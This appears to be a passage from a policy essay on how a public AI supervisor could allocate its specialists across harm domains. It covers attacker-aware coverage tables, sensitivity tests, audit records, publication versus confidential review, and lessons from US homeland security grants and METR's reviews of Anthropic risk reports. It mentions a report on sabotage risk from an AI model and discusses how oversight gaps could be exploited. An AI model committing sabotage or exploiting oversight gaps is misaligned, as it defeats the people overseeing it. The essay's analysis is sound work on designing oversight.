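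| Loss doubled | Coverage (hospitals, banks, universities, museums) | Plan corrected (£ million) | Plan unchanged (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71, 0.52, 0.27, 0 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| Hospitals, to £200 million | 0.84, 0.46, 0.20, 0 | 32.1 | 58.1 |
| Banks, to £120 million | 0.65, 0.71, 0.13, 0 | 34.6 | 58.1 |
| Universities, to £80 million | 0.62, 0.36, 0.52, 0 | 38.3 | 58.1 |
| Museums, to £20 million | 0.71, 0.52, 0.27, 0 | 29.0 | 29.0 |

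Doubling the estimated loss from universities moves the most coverage, about a quarter of a unit, so the supervisor should put its effort into that estimate. It can leave the museum estimate as it is, since doubling it moves no coverage, unless someone can argue that the true loss is above £29 million, nearly three times the current figure.

This advice assumes that the university figure is at least as doubtful as those for hospitals and banks, because an error in any of the three is expensive. Correcting an estimate that is half the true loss saves most at hospitals, while correcting one that is twice the true loss saves most at universities. When both kinds of error are equally likely, correcting any of the three figures saves about £15 million on average, so the supervisor should start with the one it trusts least. That may well be the university figure, since stolen research is harder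 to price than cancelled operations or missing deposits.

The result for museums also depends on the budget. With a budget of 2.2 units, a museum loss of £20 million would justify some coverage there, so the supervisor should repeat the test whenever its capacity changes. It should also vary non-numerical assumptions, such as how it has split the list of harms and whether attackers respond to defences. It can stop once no plausible change would alter its choice between plans.

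The Department of Homeland Security often gave heavy weight to consequences, which analysts could estimate more easily, and less to threat, which was highly uncertain. The National Research Council called this unacceptable and asked the department to state the uncertainty openly. An AI supervisor would make the same mistake if it gave biological misuse a low weight because nobody knows how many people would attempt it.

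### A record that outsiders can check

Outsiders can repeat these tests only if the supervisor has written down how it reached the allocation. When the National Research Council's committee examined the department's grants, it was offered a person who could answer questions but received no documents on the risk calculations. An earlier committee could understand the bioterrorism software only by meeting with its developers. Security was apparently not the reason for the missing documentation.

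The record can be short. For the four-domain plan it might read:

| What the record should contain | Example entry |
|---|---|
| The list of harms and who chose it | Four kinds of target, which the head of the cyber team proposed and the board approved |
| The estimates and weights, with their sources | Losses of £100, £60, £40 and £10 million; a pound of loss counts the same everywhere |
| The alternatives considered | Filling from the top (£40.0 million if an attacker chooses) and sharing in proportion (£34.3 million) |
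| The domains left uncovered, and why | Museums, because even a certain success there would cost less than an attack elsewhere |
| What would change the plan | A museum loss above £29 million or a university loss below about £19 million |

Supervisors will be most tempted to leave the uncovered domains out of the record. But if an attack on a museum later succeeds, a supervisor that didn't record the gap cannot show that it was deliberate.

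Parts of such a record are already public. OpenAI publishes its tracked categories and the criteria behind them, and the British government announced in 2025 that the AI Security Institute would not focus on bias. But readers can't tell from a list of harms and reasons how many people work on each harm or which alternatives the organization rejected, so the list is not yet an allocation.

Outside reviewers have begun the related job of examining AI companies' claims about risk. In March, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the danger of sabotage by one of Anthropic's models and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly. In May 2026, METR found that another Anthropic report, on AI that speeds up AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with the sample size and framing of a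 staff survey.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between capabilities and safety, which comes close to auditing an allocation. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A company that invites a reviewer can also limit what the reviewer examines, so a dependable review of priorities probably needs a reviewer with legal powers.

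The national auditor is the obvious choice to check a public supervisor's allocation, as GAO was for the homeland security grants. It does not depend on the supervisor's goodwill, but it would have to borrow technical specialists, many of whom have ties to AI companies. METR, for example, disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague had reviewed that member's work. In such a small field, disclosing ties and having a second person review the work may be the best remedy available.

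### How much to publish

Publishing an allocation makes political interference easier to spot, lets outsiders correct errors, and may deter some offenders. It can also show attackers the gaps. Knowing a levelled plan doesn't help attackers if the plan is correct, so the danger comes from the supervisor's mistakes, which publication also helps to correct.

Suppose an attack on universities would cost £80 million, but the supervisor still believes it would cost £40 million. An attacker who knows the coverage chooses universities and causes an expected loss of £58.1 million. An attacker who doesn't know it chooses hospitals, where an attack would cost the most, and causes an expected loss of £29.0 million. If someone points out the error, the supervisor adopts the corrected plan, which has an expected loss of £38.3 million. Suppose also that the chance of someone spotting the error is 50%, whether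 the supervisor publishes the plan or shows it to a reviewer in confidence.

| Chance that attackers learn an unpublished plan | Publish (£ million) | Keep secret (£ million) | Confidential review (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.2 | 43.5 | 40.9 |
| 90% | 48.2 | 55.2 | 46.7 |

Publication is better than secrecy only when attackers would probably discover the coverage anyway, for instance by making many small attempts. Confidential review does best in both rows. Publication could still do better than confidential review if thousands of readers were much more likely than one reviewer to spot the error.

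A sensible compromise is to publish the method, the list of harms, the weights and the total staff in each broad domain, keep schedules and unfixed weaknesses secret, and show the detailed coverage only to a reviewer. The supervisor can be more open about harms that don't involve an attacker, such as transcription errors, because nobody can exploit a gap in their oversight. However, a developer that knew its system would escape inspection might take less care.

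Confidential review still leaves the public dependent on the reviewer. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where they have to trust METR, but they can't check its central estimate. A public supervisor could go further by letting the auditor decide what to withhold.

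### Guaranteed shares and political pressure

Politicians may want part of a supervisor's capacity reserved for a harm or a group of voters they care about. US homeland security grants show how this can work. The grants guaranteed every state 0.75 percent of the money, and population determined how much each state got beyond that minimum, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Security funding formula under attack* (2003). In 2003, Wyoming received $35.50 per person and New York received $5.05, according to Government Executive's *Spreading Security* (2005). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Risk-Based Homeland Security Spending* (2006) reports that North Pole, Alaska, a town of 1,700, got $557,400 for rescue and communications equipment, or about $330 per resident.

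Joe Moore, Wyoming's head of homeland security, defended his state's share in Stateline's *On the Record* (2005). Wyoming's towns are far apart and bad weather closes the roads, so a town may have to handle an emergency alone. Hazardous materials pass through by road and rail, and the equipment is useful in accidents as well as attacks. The state had used one bomb-disposal robot seven or eight times, once to destroy nine pipe bombs. Per-person comparisons exaggerate the unfairness, because a robot costs as much in Wyoming as in New York.

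The 9/11 Commission accepted that every state and city needs some minimum capacity to respond to emergencies. But it objected to using the grants for "general revenue sharing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Responder Grant Formulas*. Tim Ransdell, who had studied the spending for a Californian research institute, told Time that basic readiness in every town would be ideal but there was too little money for it. Congress then had to decide how large a minimum share to keep guaranteeing each state. The House proposed 0.25 percent and the Senate 0.55 percent, as the St. Louis Fed (2006) noted. The difference fits the make-up of the two chambers, since small states have as many senators as large ones.

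The legal minimum is now 0.35 percent, but this figure is misleading because DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2026) calculates it from a larger total that includes the city grants. Each state is guaranteed $4.36 million, and the guarantees together make up 59 percent of the $394 million state programme, up from about 40 percent in 2003. Of the 52 recipients other than the small territories, 38 get exactly the minimum. North Carolina therefore receives the same amount as Wyoming, despite having almost twenty times as many people, and a modest change in either state's risk score would not change its grant.

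The separate $584 million for cities follows the department's own risk assessment, according to Congressional Research Service's *State and Local Homeland Security* (2026). The state guarantees take 24 percent of the two programmes' combined funding. An AI supervisor could likewise reserve a fixed part of its capacity for basic readiness and use the rest on the harms where it would do most good. One specialist in a quiet domain can read complaints, notice changes and train newcomers. The guarantee is practical only if the list of domains is short. In a staff of forty, one specialist for each of eight domains takes a fifth of the staff, while one for each of the 24 categories in MIT's repository takes three fifths.

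Governments can also reserve a minimum share of funding for particular subjects. The 2026 grants require states to spend at least 3 percent of their money on election security and 10 percent on border response and immigration enforcement. In a July letter, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), who oppose the administration, asked for the threat assessments behind related conditions on elections. An AI supervisor that receives such an instruction should record the reasons at once, so that nobody has to ask for them later.

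Ministers can legitimately change the weights between harms, but they should not change the estimates. If a minister decides that damage to universities should count for twice its cost in pounds, the supervisor can enter it as £80 million and show how the change affects other sectors. In this case, coverage of hospitals falls from 0.71 to 0.62, and the expected loss from an attack on them rises from £29.0 million to £38.3 million.

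News coverage creates similar pressure to focus on whatever has just gone wrong. The supervisor could reserve a few of its forty specialists for urgent requests and record what work each request displaced. Before moving anyone else, managers can ask whether they would have changed the plan if they had learned the same facts from a routine report.

### When to revise

METR's assessment gives some idea of how long an allocation stays valid. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. As Bot Mutiny reports, the benchmark estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If an allocation used to last a year before models outgrew it, the same amount of progress now takes

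12 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 6.3 months

or between about four and eight months across the interval. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. That would give about eight and a half months, and may be the better figure for a supervisor that oversees many companies. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so the period could soon become shorter.

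Estimates for cyber attacks may be out of date within six months because they depend mainly on what models can do. Estimates for recruitment software depend more on how employers use it and could last longer, so it makes sense to give each domain its own review date.

Tests also go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once most models score close to the maximum, a test can no longer show improvement, and a supervisor might wrongly conclude from unchanged scores that the risk is stable. Each review should therefore cover the tests as well as the staff numbers.

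Some events should prompt a review before the scheduled date:

- a model gains a new capability, for example by passing a test that no earlier model had passed
- an incident happens in an uncovered domain or by a route that the plan had ruled out
- developers introduce a new safeguard (if one halved the loss from a hospital attack, the best coverage there would fall from 0.71 to 0.51)
- another body takes over a domain or gives one up (if a financial regulator fully protected banks, the supervisor could reduce the highest remaining loss from £29.0 million to £14.3 million)

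The supervisor should set these triggers early, because confirmation can take months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months later.

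If hospitals have coverage of 0.71, attackers should succeed there 29 percent of the time, so one successful attack on a hospital is no reason to change the plan. Three successes in a row would justify a review, because they would happen only about 2 percent of the time if the coverage estimate were right and the attacks were independent. Headlines can make evidence seem broader than it is. AP (2026) summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the estimate rests on benchmark scores for well-specified tasks.

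Revising the plan on paper costs little compared with moving people. Suppose that a specialist prevents £150,000 of harm a month and could prevent £200,000 in another domain after two months of training. Over *T* months, moving is better only if

200,000(*T* − 2) > 150,000*T*

which means that *T* must be more than eight months. At METR's central estimate, the priorities might change again after six. Faster progress thus makes a plan go out of date sooner, but also makes it less worthwhile to retrain people for the new one. With only one month of training, the move would pay off after four months.

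Between major reviews, a supervisor can redirect its computing budget, which needs no retraining, and assign new recruits to the domains that need them most. But recruits may arrive late. Two homeland security offices told the National Research Council that clearances and hiring procedures took 6 to 12 months, and one used contractors' technical staff while it waited. The council's committee warned that an agency that outsources too much specialised work eventually cannot judge its contractors' competing claims. An AI supervisor should therefore keep at least one specialist of its own in every domain where it relies on contractors.
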